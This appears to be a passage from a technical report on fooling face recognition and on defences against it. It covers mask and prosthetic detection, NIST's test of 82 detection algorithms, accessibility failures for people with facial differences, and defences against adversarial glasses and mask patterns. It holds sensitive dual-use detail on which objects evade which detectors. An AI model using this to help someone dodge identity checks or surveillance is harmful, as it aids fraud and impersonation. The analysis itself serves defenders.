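One explanation is that criminals have little use for such objects. A photograph opens many phones, a paper mask may get past a clocking-in machine, and a lookalike needs no disguise. Someone who wanted a computed object would have to find a recogniser to design it against, hope that the pattern also worked on the real system, and then use it in person. RealAI considered the algorithm difficult to develop, but warned that the attack would become much easier if someone released the code. Researchers have published many such methods since then, so difficulty alone is a weaker explanation than it was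 in 2021, though the simpler alternatives are still available.

The other explanation is that the attacks happen and nobody recognises them, because the system records a successful impersonation as an ordinary match. In the two best-described cases of worn or handheld masks, the people who raised the alarm were a passenger who saw a young stranger try to take the old man's seat and a resident with surveillance footage. Human observers are unreliable too. The University of York's *Some hyper-realistic masks more believable than human faces, study suggests* (2019) refers to dozens of criminal cases involving realistic silicone masks, and those are only the cases that somebody eventually discovered. One was a series of bank robberies in Ohio in 2010 by a white man whose mask made him look black.

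Under-detection is a much better explanation for the scarcity of recorded dodging cases than for the scarcity of recorded financial fraud. Someone who walks past a watchlist camera unrecognised leaves no victim to complain and no false match to investigate. A person whose account has been emptied will usually complain, and the bank may have kept the picture that passed the check. Patterned glasses or a printed piece across the nose would look odd to an investigator who examined that picture, though the investigator might still file the case as a photograph or mask attack, especially if the piece looked like part of the victim's face.

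Suppose investigators identify the method in one in ten frauds that use a computed object. If 30 such frauds had taken place, the chance that investigators had identified none would be about 4%. If they identify only one in a thousand cases of dodging, the chance that they had identified none of 30 would be about 97%. Both detection rates are invented, but the gap between them is realistic. The lack of known cases is therefore moderate evidence that criminals seldom use computed objects to steal from accounts, but almost no evidence about how often people use them to avoid being recognised.

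## Detecting masks and prosthetics

Investigators who discover that someone wore a mask or other object to fool facial recognition usually do so after the money has been stolen. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is meant to detect the object while the wearer is still in front of the camera. Passive PAD uses only the pictures that the camera would take anyway, while active PAD requires the user to do something, such as blink. Some devices also have extra sensors or lights that can be used for PAD, but many organisations cannot choose the camera. For example, Ngan and colleagues describe a passport office that receives a portrait from a shop and has only the picture to check.

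### What a detector can look for

Surface texture is the easiest cue to capture, because one ordinary picture is enough. Paper shows printing dots, a screen shows its pixel grid, and a moulded mask often lacks pores and fine hairs. Blur and compression erase these details from skin and masks alike, so the cue is less reliable at a distance or with a poor camera. A prosthetic over the nose leaves real skin on most of the face, so a detector that scores the face as a whole may accept it as genuine.

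Depth measurements reveal a flat photograph but are much less effective against a mask with the right contours. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues consider them ineffective against masks that reproduce the whole structure of a face. They add that even a photograph on a flexible backing can fool some simple 3D systems.

Infrared images can reveal a fake face by its material. Most screens emit very little near-infrared light, so a face on a phone looks dark in an infrared image, and printed paper usually stands out too. The AT3D pieces did not stand out, so this method works only for some materials. Sunlight also contains a lot of infrared, which can overwhelm the light from the device's own lamp.

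Some software detects masks by checking for a pulse. Blood absorbs light, so skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and a video can record the change. An opaque mask should hide it. But the signal is faint, and a two-second check captures only two or three beats. Movement, flickering lights and video compression can obscure the signal. Someone wearing a partial prosthetic still has a visible pulse in their cheeks and forehead, so the software has to find the patch where the pulse is missing.

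Asking a person to blink or turn their head defeats a still photograph, and usually an old recording, which is unlikely to show the right movement at the right time. The test works poorly against anything worn, because a person in a flexible mask or a prosthetic can still turn and blink. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues note that even a paper mask can pass a blink test if it leaves the wearer's own eyes visible.

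In a similar test, the phone's screen flashes a random series of colours, and the software checks that the face reflects them in the right order. With six flashes and four possible colours there are 4⁶, or 4,096, different series, so an old recording would rarely match. Bright daylight can wash out the reflections. A worn object also reflects the colours in the right order, so the software has to detect slight differences between its reflections and those of skin.

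Asking the person to move and flashing coloured light at their face are most useful for checking that the camera is viewing something live. Someone wearing a mask or prosthetic is live, so the detector has to rely mainly on texture, infrared reflection and pulse. These signals all depend on the material or on how much of the face it covers.

### Why new materials cause trouble

Engineers train most detectors on a collection of genuine faces and attacks, and a detector can learn any difference that separates the two groups. If all the masks were photographed in one room and all the genuine faces in another, the detector could learn to recognise the room instead of the mask. The silicone-mask tests showed a milder version of this problem, as the best detector did much worse on phones that were not used in its training.

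Shadman, Murshed and Hussain (2025), in *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM*, looked at which parts of a picture a detector used. They trained a neural network on about 131,000 pictures, then tested it on 4,000 others from the same public collection. It missed 12.4% of attacks and flagged 0.95% of genuine faces. They then made heat maps of the areas that most influenced individual decisions. For one genuine picture, two of the three most important areas were not on the face. For an attack that the detector missed, the most important areas included one side of the person's body.

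Those are only examples, but another of the researchers' tests supports the same conclusion. When they hid all but a randomly chosen tenth of each picture, the detector changed its decision only 26.9% of the time. The detector may therefore have relied partly on something spread across the whole picture, such as camera noise or compression, which would probably change with a different camera.

Some designers deliberately use the background. Raha and Chae (2025), in *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image*, trained a small network on face pictures that included some of the surroundings, because a face in a photograph or on a screen is usually surrounded by paper or screen. Their average of APCER and BPCER was 2.7% on ten people from their own dataset, all filmed indoors with one model of tablet. This may be a sensible way to detect photographs, but a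 person wearing a prosthetic has real surroundings, which would count as evidence that the face is genuine.

A cross-dataset test, in which researchers train a detector on some collections and test it on another, gives a better idea of how well it would work elsewhere. Raha and Chae cite a 2018 method that combined depth and pulse. Its average error in such tests was 27.6% on one collection and 28.4% on another, compared with 50% for guessing.

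Some recent results are better, but they vary widely. The best detector in the 2025 nylon-mask study had an average equal error rate of about 2% for masks over human faces, but it seemed to fail almost completely on another nylon attack after one of its four training runs. The detectors in the 2026 reflection study missed most pictures of a face on a laptop screen, so a new camera set-up can cause as many errors as a new material.

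*UniAttackData+* (2025), which describes a competition held that year, attributes the problem to training collections that cover too few kinds of attack. The competition's own collection has 2,875 participants and 54 kinds of attack, of which 40 are digital and only 14 are physical. Adding more kinds should help detectors recognise those and similar ones, but an attacker can always try something else. Engineers can instead train a detector on genuine faces alone and have it flag anything unusual, but it would also tend to flag scars, bandages and medical prosthetics.

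### Testing by type of object

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing PAD, groups attacks by the type of object and measures the error rate for each type. In NIST's version, a detector gives every picture a score, and a higher score means that it looks more like an attack. For a threshold T,

APCER(T) = 1 − (1/P) · Σ H(p_i − T)

BPCER(T) = (1/N) · Σ H(b_i − T)

Here the p_i are the scores of P attacks of one type, the b_i are the scores of N genuine pictures, and H is 1 if the number in brackets is zero or more and 0 otherwise. If five attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 misses two of them, so the APCER is 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would cut the APCER to 20%, but more genuine pictures would probably be classified as attacks.

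Pooling all types of attack into one miss rate would be misleading, because the rate would depend on how many pictures of each type the tester had. One algorithm in NIST's 2023 test caught every silicone mask, but its miss rate across all the impersonation images (excluding zoomed-in copies) would have been about 45%. More than half of those images came from one type of attack, and without that type the rate would have been about 8%.

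APCER measures single presentations, but a real attacker may be able to try again. At the FIDO Alliance's stricter limit of 7% for any one kind of object, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 52% chance of getting in at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a mask that fails once will often fail again for the same reason, so the operator's limit on attempts and the variety of objects in the test both matter.

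Repeated attempts with the same masks can also make a result look more certain than it is, as in the silicone-mask tests. A laboratory that makes 150 attempts with the same three masks learns much more about those three than about masks in general.

### NIST's comparison of 82 algorithms

NIST's test is the broadest public comparison of face PAD software. It covered 82 prototype algorithms that 45 developers submitted in January and February 2023. Ngan and colleagues tested them on about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 attack images, which used nine types of object. They named only the three types that several developers could detect well: photographs and screens, flexible silicone masks, and protective face masks such as surgical ones.

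The table shows the share of impersonation attacks missed when each algorithm could flag no more than 1% of genuine pictures. The medians come from ranking the 82 individual results. For the last column, NIST added the scores of four of the better algorithms.

| Object | Images | Best algorithm | Median | Four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges visible | 1,417 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
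| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 41% | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 82% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 92% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 89% | 0.6% |

The products varied widely. Some software could detect silicone masks perfectly, but one of these products picked at random would probably have missed most of them.

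The medians make the algorithms look somewhat worse than they were. Sixteen algorithms missed every silicone mask when limited to flagging 1% of genuine pictures, but one of them could catch at least 99% of the masks when allowed to flag 1.4%. It apparently had no useful setting just below the limit. Another five failed to process some genuine pictures, and these made up more than 1% of the total. NIST counts such failures as alarms, so those five could not meet the limit at any setting that caught attacks.

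No algorithm was best at everything. The one that caught every silicone mask missed 72% of type 7, and the one that did best on type 1 missed 49% of the silicone masks. The combination did so well because each algorithm could catch what another missed. But NIST chose the four partly because they had done well on these same images, so the gain from combining them might be smaller on new images.

The zoomed-in photographs show how much some algorithms depended on the surroundings. One missed 1.6% of photographs and screens when the edges and the holder's hands were visible, but 60% when they were not. Other algorithms evidently did not need to see the edges. NIST's tables show that several had lower error rates on the zoomed-in photographs, in one case 37% instead of 60%, although NIST says that error rates rose for every algorithm.

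Video helped some algorithms but not others. Small differences in the miss rate mean little because there were only 79 impersonation videos, so a single attack changes the rate by more than a percentage point.

Twenty-seven of the algorithms had a separate function for detecting evasion, which NIST tested partly on the same pictures. They generally did worse at this. On the type 4 images, the best missed 62%, compared with 13% for impersonation detection. All but a few of the 27 had trouble even with ordinary protective masks, although the best two detected every one.

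NIST does not appear to have published a later round, so these results describe software that is almost four years old. The test also left out depth and infrared cameras, coloured light and requests for the user to move. A phone with such sensors may do much better than anything in the table, or may have different weaknesses.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate for a biometric product shows that a particular version met fixed limits when a laboratory attacked it with a particular set of objects. This is useful because it rules out products that fail against a simple photograph, as many phones still do, and because it comes from someone other than the seller. If the laboratory tested the whole system, the acceptance rate (the IAPAR) also depends on the recogniser, whereas a certificate for PAD alone shows only how often the attack check failed.

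A test result is much weaker evidence about objects that were not in the test set. Laboratories can test photographs, screens and masks on every product in much the same way, but the designer of an adversarial object uses a recogniser to compute it. A fair test would require new objects computed for the product being tested, or at least several that had worked on other recognisers. A printed copy of a pattern from an old paper would be a weak test, because many of those patterns work poorly on recognisers they were not designed for. NIST has not disclosed whether any of its six unnamed types was an adversarial object.

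The limits on impersonation also do not apply to dodging. A product could reject every mask of another person and still fail to recognise a customer wearing patterned glasses, so such a certificate is not evidence that a police force's watchlist cameras are hard to fool.

Certificates can also omit how often a system rejects particular groups of genuine users. Che (2026) reports in *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* that a product from the British company iProov that uses coloured light earned FIDO certification in 2024, with a false rejection rate of 0.14% in the laboratory. The certificate gives no separate figure for people with facial differences.

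### False alarms among a million users

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, even with a good detector. Suppose a bank runs 1,000,000 face checks, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector misses 5% of attacks (the APCER) and flags 1% of genuine checks as attacks (the BPCER). On average, the detector would catch 95 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
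| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine users | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, if a share π of all sessions are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

(1 − APCER) · π / ( (1 − APCER) · π + BPCER · (1 − π) )

Catching the last five attacks would barely change this figure, because 100 real alarms among 10,099 is 0.99%. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference. With a BPCER of 0.1%, about 8.7% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 genuine users.

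The detector is still useful because it has stopped 95 of 100 attacks, but it is hard to decide what to do with the 10,094 people it flagged. Staff who examine them one by one will see about 105 genuine customers for every attacker, and may come to assume that an alarm means bad lighting.

NIST expects operators of passport gates to limit false alarms, because most travellers are honest and an officer has to respond to every alarm. For access to bank accounts, it expects operators to limit missed attacks instead and to accept more rejected customers.

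Letting people try again would reduce the number of genuine users who are rejected, but by less than if errors were independent. With independent errors, a second try would cut that number from 9,999 to about 100 and let through only about five more attackers. In practice, someone who failed because of a shadow may pass a moment later, but someone who failed because of the shape of their face will probably fail every time.

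### People the check rejects

Face Equality International, a campaign group for people with facial differences, published survey results in *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024). The 60 usable responses came from people with conditions including burns, birthmarks, facial paralysis and reconstruction after cancer. The table shows how often face recognition worked for those who had tried it.

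| | Never | Occasionally | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 12% | 23% | 23% | 27% |
| Banking and similar apps | 14% | 4% | 29% | 21% |

Phones did better. Face unlock usually or always worked for 62%, although it never worked for 8%.

These figures cannot show how often any product fails, because people who had had trouble were more likely to answer, there was no comparison group, and participants often could not tell what had gone wrong. A gate may reject someone because the recogniser finds too little similarity to an old passport photograph, rather than because of PAD. One participant never reached either check, because a new phone kept prompting them to raise their chin and could not register their small jaw.

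Some of the accounts do sound like PAD errors. One participant could not open a bank account because the app "would not approve that I was human". Another, who had a job offer, could not complete the background check because identity apps did not accept their face as real. Face Equality International also saw hints that people whose conditions affect facial movement had more trouble. It suggests that requests to blink might be one reason, but says it has too little data to be sure.

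A detector with a low average error rate can still wrongly flag many of these people. The group cites an estimate that 72 million people, about 0.9% of the world's population, have a facial difference. A detector that flagged all of them and nobody else would still have a BPCER below 1%. In a laboratory test with 300 volunteers who matched the general population, only two or three would have a facial difference, far too few to measure their error rate. Testers would have to recruit such people deliberately and report their results separately.

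An artificial nose or the skin around an artificial eye may be made of silicone, like many masks, so a detector that looks for silicone cannot distinguish a medical prosthetic from a disguise. The survey did not report results for people with prosthetics, and NIST did not report BPCER for them. An operator could enrol these users with their prosthetics on and let them skip or replace the PAD check, but someone would first have to confirm their identity in another way.

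In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, tried to open an account at a bank branch, where staff insisted that she blink for the camera, according to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*. Her injuries made this impossible. She and other survivors petitioned India's Supreme Court, which heard their case together with that of Amar Jain, who is blind.

The court ruled on 30 April 2025, in *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* (2025), that access to digital services is part of the constitutional right to life and liberty. Among its 20 directions, it ordered the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, to tell the firms it regulates to offer ways of proving liveness other than blinking. The bank also had to make clear that these firms could enrol customers by video, where blinking is not compulsory. The court also ordered human review of applications that fail because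 of accessibility problems, by an officer who can override an automated rejection.

That August, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) amended its rules so that the liveness check "shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs". Officers must also record their reasons for rejecting an application. The rule does not specify which alternative a firm must offer, and Che points out that winning the case does not settle what will happen when the petitioners next open the app.

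According to Che, Apple lets someone who cannot move their head set up Face ID while holding still, and lets anyone turn off the requirement to look at the phone with open eyes. But a face registered from fewer angles may be harder to recognise later, and turning off the attention requirement removes a safeguard.

Alternatives can weaken the security of a bank's system too, because an attacker can claim to need whichever one is easiest to fool. A video call with staff relies on a person to notice a mask, which people often fail to do. But this is a weak reason to keep the blink requirement. Blinking rules out a plain photograph, which other cues can also catch, but it does almost nothing against a mask or prosthetic that leaves the wearer's eyes free to blink.

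## Training recognisers to resist worn patterns

PAD may detect few signs of an attack when a living person wears patterned glasses. Engineers can also change the recogniser so that it is less sensitive to such patterns or ignores the part of the picture that contains one. Several of these defences did well in their designers' tests but much worse when other researchers tested them.

### Attacking the recogniser during training

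The most common method is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own recogniser while they train it. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* gives the aim as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ], where no value in δ exceeds ε

Here x is a training photograph, y is the person in it, δ is a change to the photograph, and θ stands for the recogniser's internal numbers. L is the loss, which is high when the recogniser f gives the wrong name. The inner part searches for the most damaging change within the limit ε, and the outer part searches for values of θ that keep the loss low despite that change.

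Nobody can solve this exactly, so the computer alternates between two steps. It first uses the gradient to alter a batch of photographs until the recogniser tends to get them wrong. It then adjusts the recogniser to name the altered photographs correctly, and repeats with a new batch. Kilany and Mahfouz note that this takes longer than ordinary training and that the recogniser may still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

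The choice of ε and of where δ may fall therefore matters a great deal. The 2019 researchers trained a ten-person recogniser to resist faint changes across the whole picture, then tested it on faces with digitally added patterned eyeglass frames like those from 2016. Under a strong attack, the most resistant version correctly identified fewer than 40% of faces. It also recognised fewer than 70% of ordinary photographs, compared with 98.94% for the undefended recogniser.

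The training did work against faint changes to the photographs. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the undefended recogniser got every photograph wrong, while one of the retrained versions got 73.62% right. The researchers concluded that they had trained the recogniser against the wrong kind of attack.

If glasses frames cover 6.5% of a picture and can change each value there by up to 255 steps, the average change over the whole picture can reach 16.6 steps, about twice the faint attack's limit. All of that change falls around the eyes. A network can resist faint changes by ignoring small differences in brightness, but this doesn't help against large ones.

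### Training with simulated patches

The researchers then trained against patches instead, and called the method Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA). The computer slides a grey rectangle, about a tenth the size of the picture, across the face to find where it most disrupts recognition. It fills the rectangle there with a computed pattern, then trains the recogniser to identify the person anyway.

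DOA protected the ten-person recogniser from the digital frames much better than the earlier training had. Changing the rectangle's proportions made little difference as long as its area stayed about the same, which suggested that the protection might extend to other shapes.

Two of DOA's three designers, Tong and Vorobeychik, later helped to test that in *FACESEC* (2021). With Chen and other colleagues, they attacked five recognisers: VGGFace, FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace. They digitally added eyeglass frames, stickers on the forehead and cheeks, a face mask with a grid of 128 coloured squares, or faint changes to the whole picture.

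The first tests used undefended closed-set recognisers, each choosing among 100 people, and varied what the attacker knew. An attacker without full knowledge had to compute the pattern on substitute networks. The table shows how often dodging succeeded, averaged over the five recognisers.

| What the attacker knew | Whole picture | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither architecture nor training data | 75.6% | 10.8% | 2.2% | 27.6% |
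| Training data | 78.8% | 13.0% | 2.6% | 35.8% |
| Architecture | 91.4% | 54.8% | 39.6% | 67.6% |
| Both | 97.8% | 99.2% | 97.4% | 99.6% |

Knowing the architecture raised the glasses' success rate from about 11% to 55%, while knowing the training data raised it only to 13%. The test probably exaggerates this difference. Tong and colleagues built each closed-set recogniser from a public, pretrained network, and an attacker who knew the architecture seems to have started from the same network. If so, the attacker had a model closely related to the target as well as knowledge of its design.

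A comparison of open-set recognisers, which use embeddings and a threshold, avoids this problem. Faint changes to the whole picture, computed on one FaceNet network, fooled another trained on different photographs 94% of the time. Between ArcFace networks that shared their training data but not their architecture, the rate was only around 50%. Architecture does seem to matter more than training data, though this comparison is weak evidence about worn patterns.

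Impersonation was much harder. Without inside knowledge, no worn pattern succeeded more than 2% of the time on the closed-set recognisers, and most stayed below 10% on the open-set ones. With full knowledge, success rates on the closed-set recognisers ranged from 50% to 100%.

### Open-set systems and face masks

Worn patterns hid people from open-set recognisers more easily than from closed-set ones. The next table compares dodging by attackers with no inside knowledge.

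| Pattern | VGGFace, closed | VGGFace, open | FaceNet, closed | FaceNet, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |
| Whole picture | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable, but the last row shows the opposite. One likely reason for the difference is that dodging a closed-set recogniser requires somebody else to score higher than the wearer, whereas dodging an open-set system only requires the wearer's score to fall below a threshold (here set for a false match rate of 0.1%). Covering part of the face makes that easier, whatever the pattern. The researchers do not report results for a plain mask, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from the computed colours.

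The face mask was usually the most effective worn pattern, and it also outperformed the others when several people shared one design. A single mask pattern computed for 20 people hid 56% to 91% of them from the closed-set recognisers and 92% to 100% from the open-set ones. A shared glasses pattern hid only 2% to 62% of people from the closed-set recognisers.

After the researchers retrained all five closed-set recognisers with DOA, mask patterns still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of them. One of these, VGGFace, did better against patterned glasses and stickers, correctly identifying over 70% of the people wearing them. On the fifth, FaceNet, the masks' success rate fell from 100% to 24%, but glasses and stickers remained a bigger problem.

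The mask's size may explain part of this. It took up about a quarter of the picture before the software fitted it to the face, compared with a tenth for DOA's training rectangles. But size would not explain why FaceNet resisted masks better than glasses. An engineer could not have predicted from one recogniser how the training would affect another.

### Finding the pattern and blanking it out

Another approach is to find the suspicious area of the image and remove it before recognition. *IAP* (2025), which describes an attack with barely visible patches, mentions two defences that do this. SAC (Segment and Complete) trains a second network to outline patches, and PatchZero looks for them pixel by pixel.

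Blanking out a worn pattern leaves the recogniser with less of the face, even when the pattern's outline is known exactly. In *RADAP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this with glasses-shaped patterns on a recogniser of 100 people. With the exact outline to blank out, the recogniser was 64.23% accurate. Training it on faces with random, irregular areas covered raised its accuracy to 91.42%. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.39%, when a network located the pattern instead.

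When Liu and colleagues computed patterns to fool that network as well as the recogniser, accuracy fell to 16.45%. They responded by dividing the picture into an 8-by-8 grid of cells, each with 196 pixels. If the network marks more than 14 pixels in a cell, the software blanks the whole cell. Otherwise it leaves the cell unchanged. An attacker must therefore hide nearly all of the pattern from the network, because 15 marked pixels are enough to blank a cell.

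The table shows how many people the recogniser named correctly when the attacker did and did not take the defence into account.

| Defence | No pattern | Glasses, defence ignored | Glasses, defence attacked | Mask, defence ignored | Mask, defence attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOA | 80.07% | 3.15% | 3.15% | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| SAC | 92.97% | 30.76% | 14.42% | 79.24% | 69.83% |
| RADAP without grid | 94.00% | 91.39% | 16.45% | 87.46% | 4.61% |
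| RADAP with grid | 94.01% | 84.72% | 82.85% | 83.55% | 81.81% |

With the grid, the defence does a few points worse against attackers who ignore it and more than 60 points better against attackers who take it into account. That is a good trade, but a better attack might do more damage. To compute a pattern by gradient, the attacker has to replace each yes-or-no decision in the software with a smooth approximation. Liu and colleagues describe doing this for the network's marks but not for the grid. Their tests with attackers who knew about the defence also covered only dodging, and only on a closed-set recogniser.

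With the grid version of the defence, five open-set recognisers still matched 73% to 98% of genuine pairs when the person wore patterned glasses, and 67% to 93% when they wore a mask. The attackers in these tests did not adapt their patterns to the defence. Blanking turns a computed pattern into an ordinary covering, which may still be enough to dodge a weak recogniser.

### Looking from several angles

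A pattern has to work from whatever angle the camera sees it. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) makes this harder by using a network that examines one view of the face, chooses another angle that should reduce its uncertainty, and combines the views into a single embedding. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the idea in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, which allows up to 16 steps, compared with four in the original.

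The researchers compared this defence with others on an open-set ArcFace recogniser, using patterns that covered 8% of the picture. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The "strongest" attack is the most successful of several designed with the defence in mind.

| Defence | Impersonation, standard attack | Impersonation, strongest | Dodging, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
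| DOA | 95.50% | 96.63% | 95.51% |
| SAC | 6.06% | 67.68% | 92.85% |
| PatchZero | 4.17% | 92.86% | 90.00% |
| Several angles (2025 version) | 2.10% | 7.37% | 14.43% |

PatchZero shows why tests against informed attackers matter. It performed almost as well as the new defence against a standard attack, but attackers who took it into account succeeded more than 90% of the time. Even when attackers ignored the defence, impersonation using the face-like patterns of Xiao and colleagues succeeded 68% of the time against SAC and 59% against PatchZero, probably because the researchers had trained both defences to find patches of random noise. Extra training on computed patterns reduced both rates to about 19%.

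Extra views from a randomly moving camera were not enough to stop every attack. A standard attack succeeded only about 4% of the time, but a pattern designed to work from many angles still succeeded 77% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the choice of angles and the network that combined the views.

These are the best results against informed attackers in any of the recent tests, but Yang and colleagues obtained them with computer-generated 3D heads and a simulated camera that could move around each head. A border gate would need several cameras, or travellers would have to turn their heads. The researchers also designed the attacks on their own defence, and an outsider might find a stronger attack.

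### How little testing has used real objects

All of these defence tests used digital pictures or simulated heads. The DOA researchers argue that such tests understate the protection, because a digital pattern does not have to survive printing and movement. The argument is reasonable for a retrained recogniser but weaker for software that looks for patches, because printing can soften the edges and shift the colours that the software has learned to find.

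Cohen and Sharif's near-infrared study is one of the few to test a defended recogniser against worn objects. The printed frames still nearly always prevented recognition, although they were much less reliable for impersonation. *RobFR* (2020), a large comparison that included nine defended face recognition models, left out patches because its designers considered them too dependent on position, shape and size for a fair comparison.

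### Mathematical guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can change the answer for a particular picture. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test pictures with both such a proof and a correct answer. If that share is 60% for patches of a given size, no patch of that size can push accuracy on the test pictures below 60%, but larger patches might.

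*PatchCleanser* (2021) gets its guarantee by covering parts of the picture. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever the patch is. The software applies each mask in turn and runs the classifier on the result. If every mask produces the same name, the software accepts that name. If the names differ, it takes each mask that produced a minority name and adds every other mask to it, one at a time. It accepts the minority name only if the name never changes, and otherwise uses the majority name.

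Suppose the classifier would name the person correctly with any two masks on the clean picture. The mask that hides the patch then produces the right name, so the masks can't all produce the same wrong one. A wrong minority answer fails the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the right name. If the right name is in the minority, it passes the second round, because the first mask already hides the patch. To certify a picture, the software only has to check every pair of masks, which is 630 pairs for 36 masks.

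*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) explains that earlier designs such as PatchGuard restrict each part of the network to a small area of the picture. PatchCleanser, by contrast, works with any classifier. Such defences can leave ordinary accuracy only slightly lower. In Liu and colleagues' tests on faces, PatchCleanser correctly identified 92.70% of people without patterns, compared with 92.97% for SAC.

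But it identified only 5.18% of people with patterned glasses and 0.44% of those with masks. The proof covers only patches that fit under one of the blocks the defence uses to hide parts of the picture, so these results do not contradict it. PatchCleanser's main comparison used a square patch covering 2% of the picture, while glasses cover more than that and stretch across the face. Engineers could certify a recogniser against a pattern over the whole lower face only if it could identify people with both that area and another equally large area hidden.

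No published method appears to offer such a guarantee for open-set face recognition against worn patterns. Wang and colleagues wrote in their survey that researchers had not applied certified defences extensively to face recognition. Work on patches continues, as in *MRCert* (2026), but the guarantees closest to open-set recognition concern small changes spread over the picture. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) covers searches for the most similar image, and *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) covers classification by embedding. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applied a related method to face recognition models and could certify only a "remarkably low" share of faces.

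*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) gives a guarantee in terms of the similarity score itself. The method averages a network's embeddings over many copies of a picture with random noise added. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered pictures is then at least

2Φ( Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − ε/σ ) − 1

Ŝ measures how well the embedding withstands the noise, on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is the strength of the noise. ε is the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared components), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Ŝ is 0.95 and ε equals σ, the similarity cannot fall below 0.48, so the person would still pass a threshold of 0.40. If ε is twice σ, the bound drops to −0.28, which is too low to be useful.

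Worn patterns are far larger than that. In a 112 × 112 pixel colour picture with values from 0 to 1, frames that cover 6.5% of the picture and change each value there by 0.5 produce a change with a total size of about 25. Even with very strong noise (σ = 1), the bound is then practically −1, the lowest score two embeddings can have.

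## Risks for phones, remote identity checks, borders and surveillance

The risk from weaknesses in face recognition depends on who has reason to exploit them, how many tries they get and whether anyone is watching. These conditions differ so much between a phone, a bank's app, a border gate and a street camera that an object that threatens one can be useless against another.

### Unlocking a phone

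An attacker trying to unlock a phone has it in hand, usually because they stole it or know its owner. They have to impersonate the owner, since the phone stays locked if it doesn't recognise a face. They can do this with nobody else watching. A successful attacker can read messages and perhaps make payments, while an owner who is wrongly rejected only has to type a passcode, which takes a few seconds.

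Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots to measure the depth of the face and takes an infrared picture. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, neural networks help protect it against masks, and it checks that the user's eyes are open and looking at the phone, which makes it harder to unlock a sleeping owner's phone. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock the phone at less than 1 in 1,000,000. The phone requires the passcode after five failed attempts, so if five random strangers each tried once, the chance that any of them would unlock it is less than 1 in 200,000.

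Apple publishes no such figure for masks, but it warns that a false match is more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. ElcomSoft's *Apple Face ID* (2025) reports that Apple and many researchers regarded the Vietnamese firm Bkav's mask as an expensive attack for specialists, so for most owners a similar-looking sibling is a more likely problem than a mask.

Google, which develops Android, sets limits on how often attacks can succeed. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sorts face and fingerprint systems into three classes by the share of fakes they accept, and Android documentation lists each class's permissions.

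| Class | Fakes accepted, at most | What a match can do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong) | 7% | Unlock the phone, confirm identity in apps, release stored keys |
| 2 (weak) | 20% | Unlock the phone, confirm identity in apps |
| 1 (convenience) | 30% | Unlock the phone |

All three classes may accept a random stranger at most once in 50,000 attempts, so a Class 3 phone may accept fakes 3,500 times as often. The limits in the table are averages, so a Class 3 phone can accept up to 40% of attempts with one kind of object, although Google strongly recommends no more than 7%. The smallest permitted test uses ten people and ten attempts each. If seven of the 100 attempts succeed, the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%.

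Tom's Hardware's *Android P Will Encourage OEMs to Adopt Stronger Biometric Systems* reported that Google admitted the 7% threshold was quite arbitrary. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* wanted it closer to 1%. According to VeridiumID's *Facial Recognition on Android Devices*, few phones, among them Google's Pixel 8, offer face unlock in the strongest class.

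Google's test covers photographs, screens and 3D-printed masks. It leaves out infrared lights and computed patterns because nobody had shown that they work against depth-based systems, but Google considers it "both possible and plausible" that somebody will. Two phones with depth cameras accepted the AT3D pieces as other people. This is only partial evidence that computed patterns can fool such systems, because the pieces were partly copies of the target's face.

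### Opening an account from home

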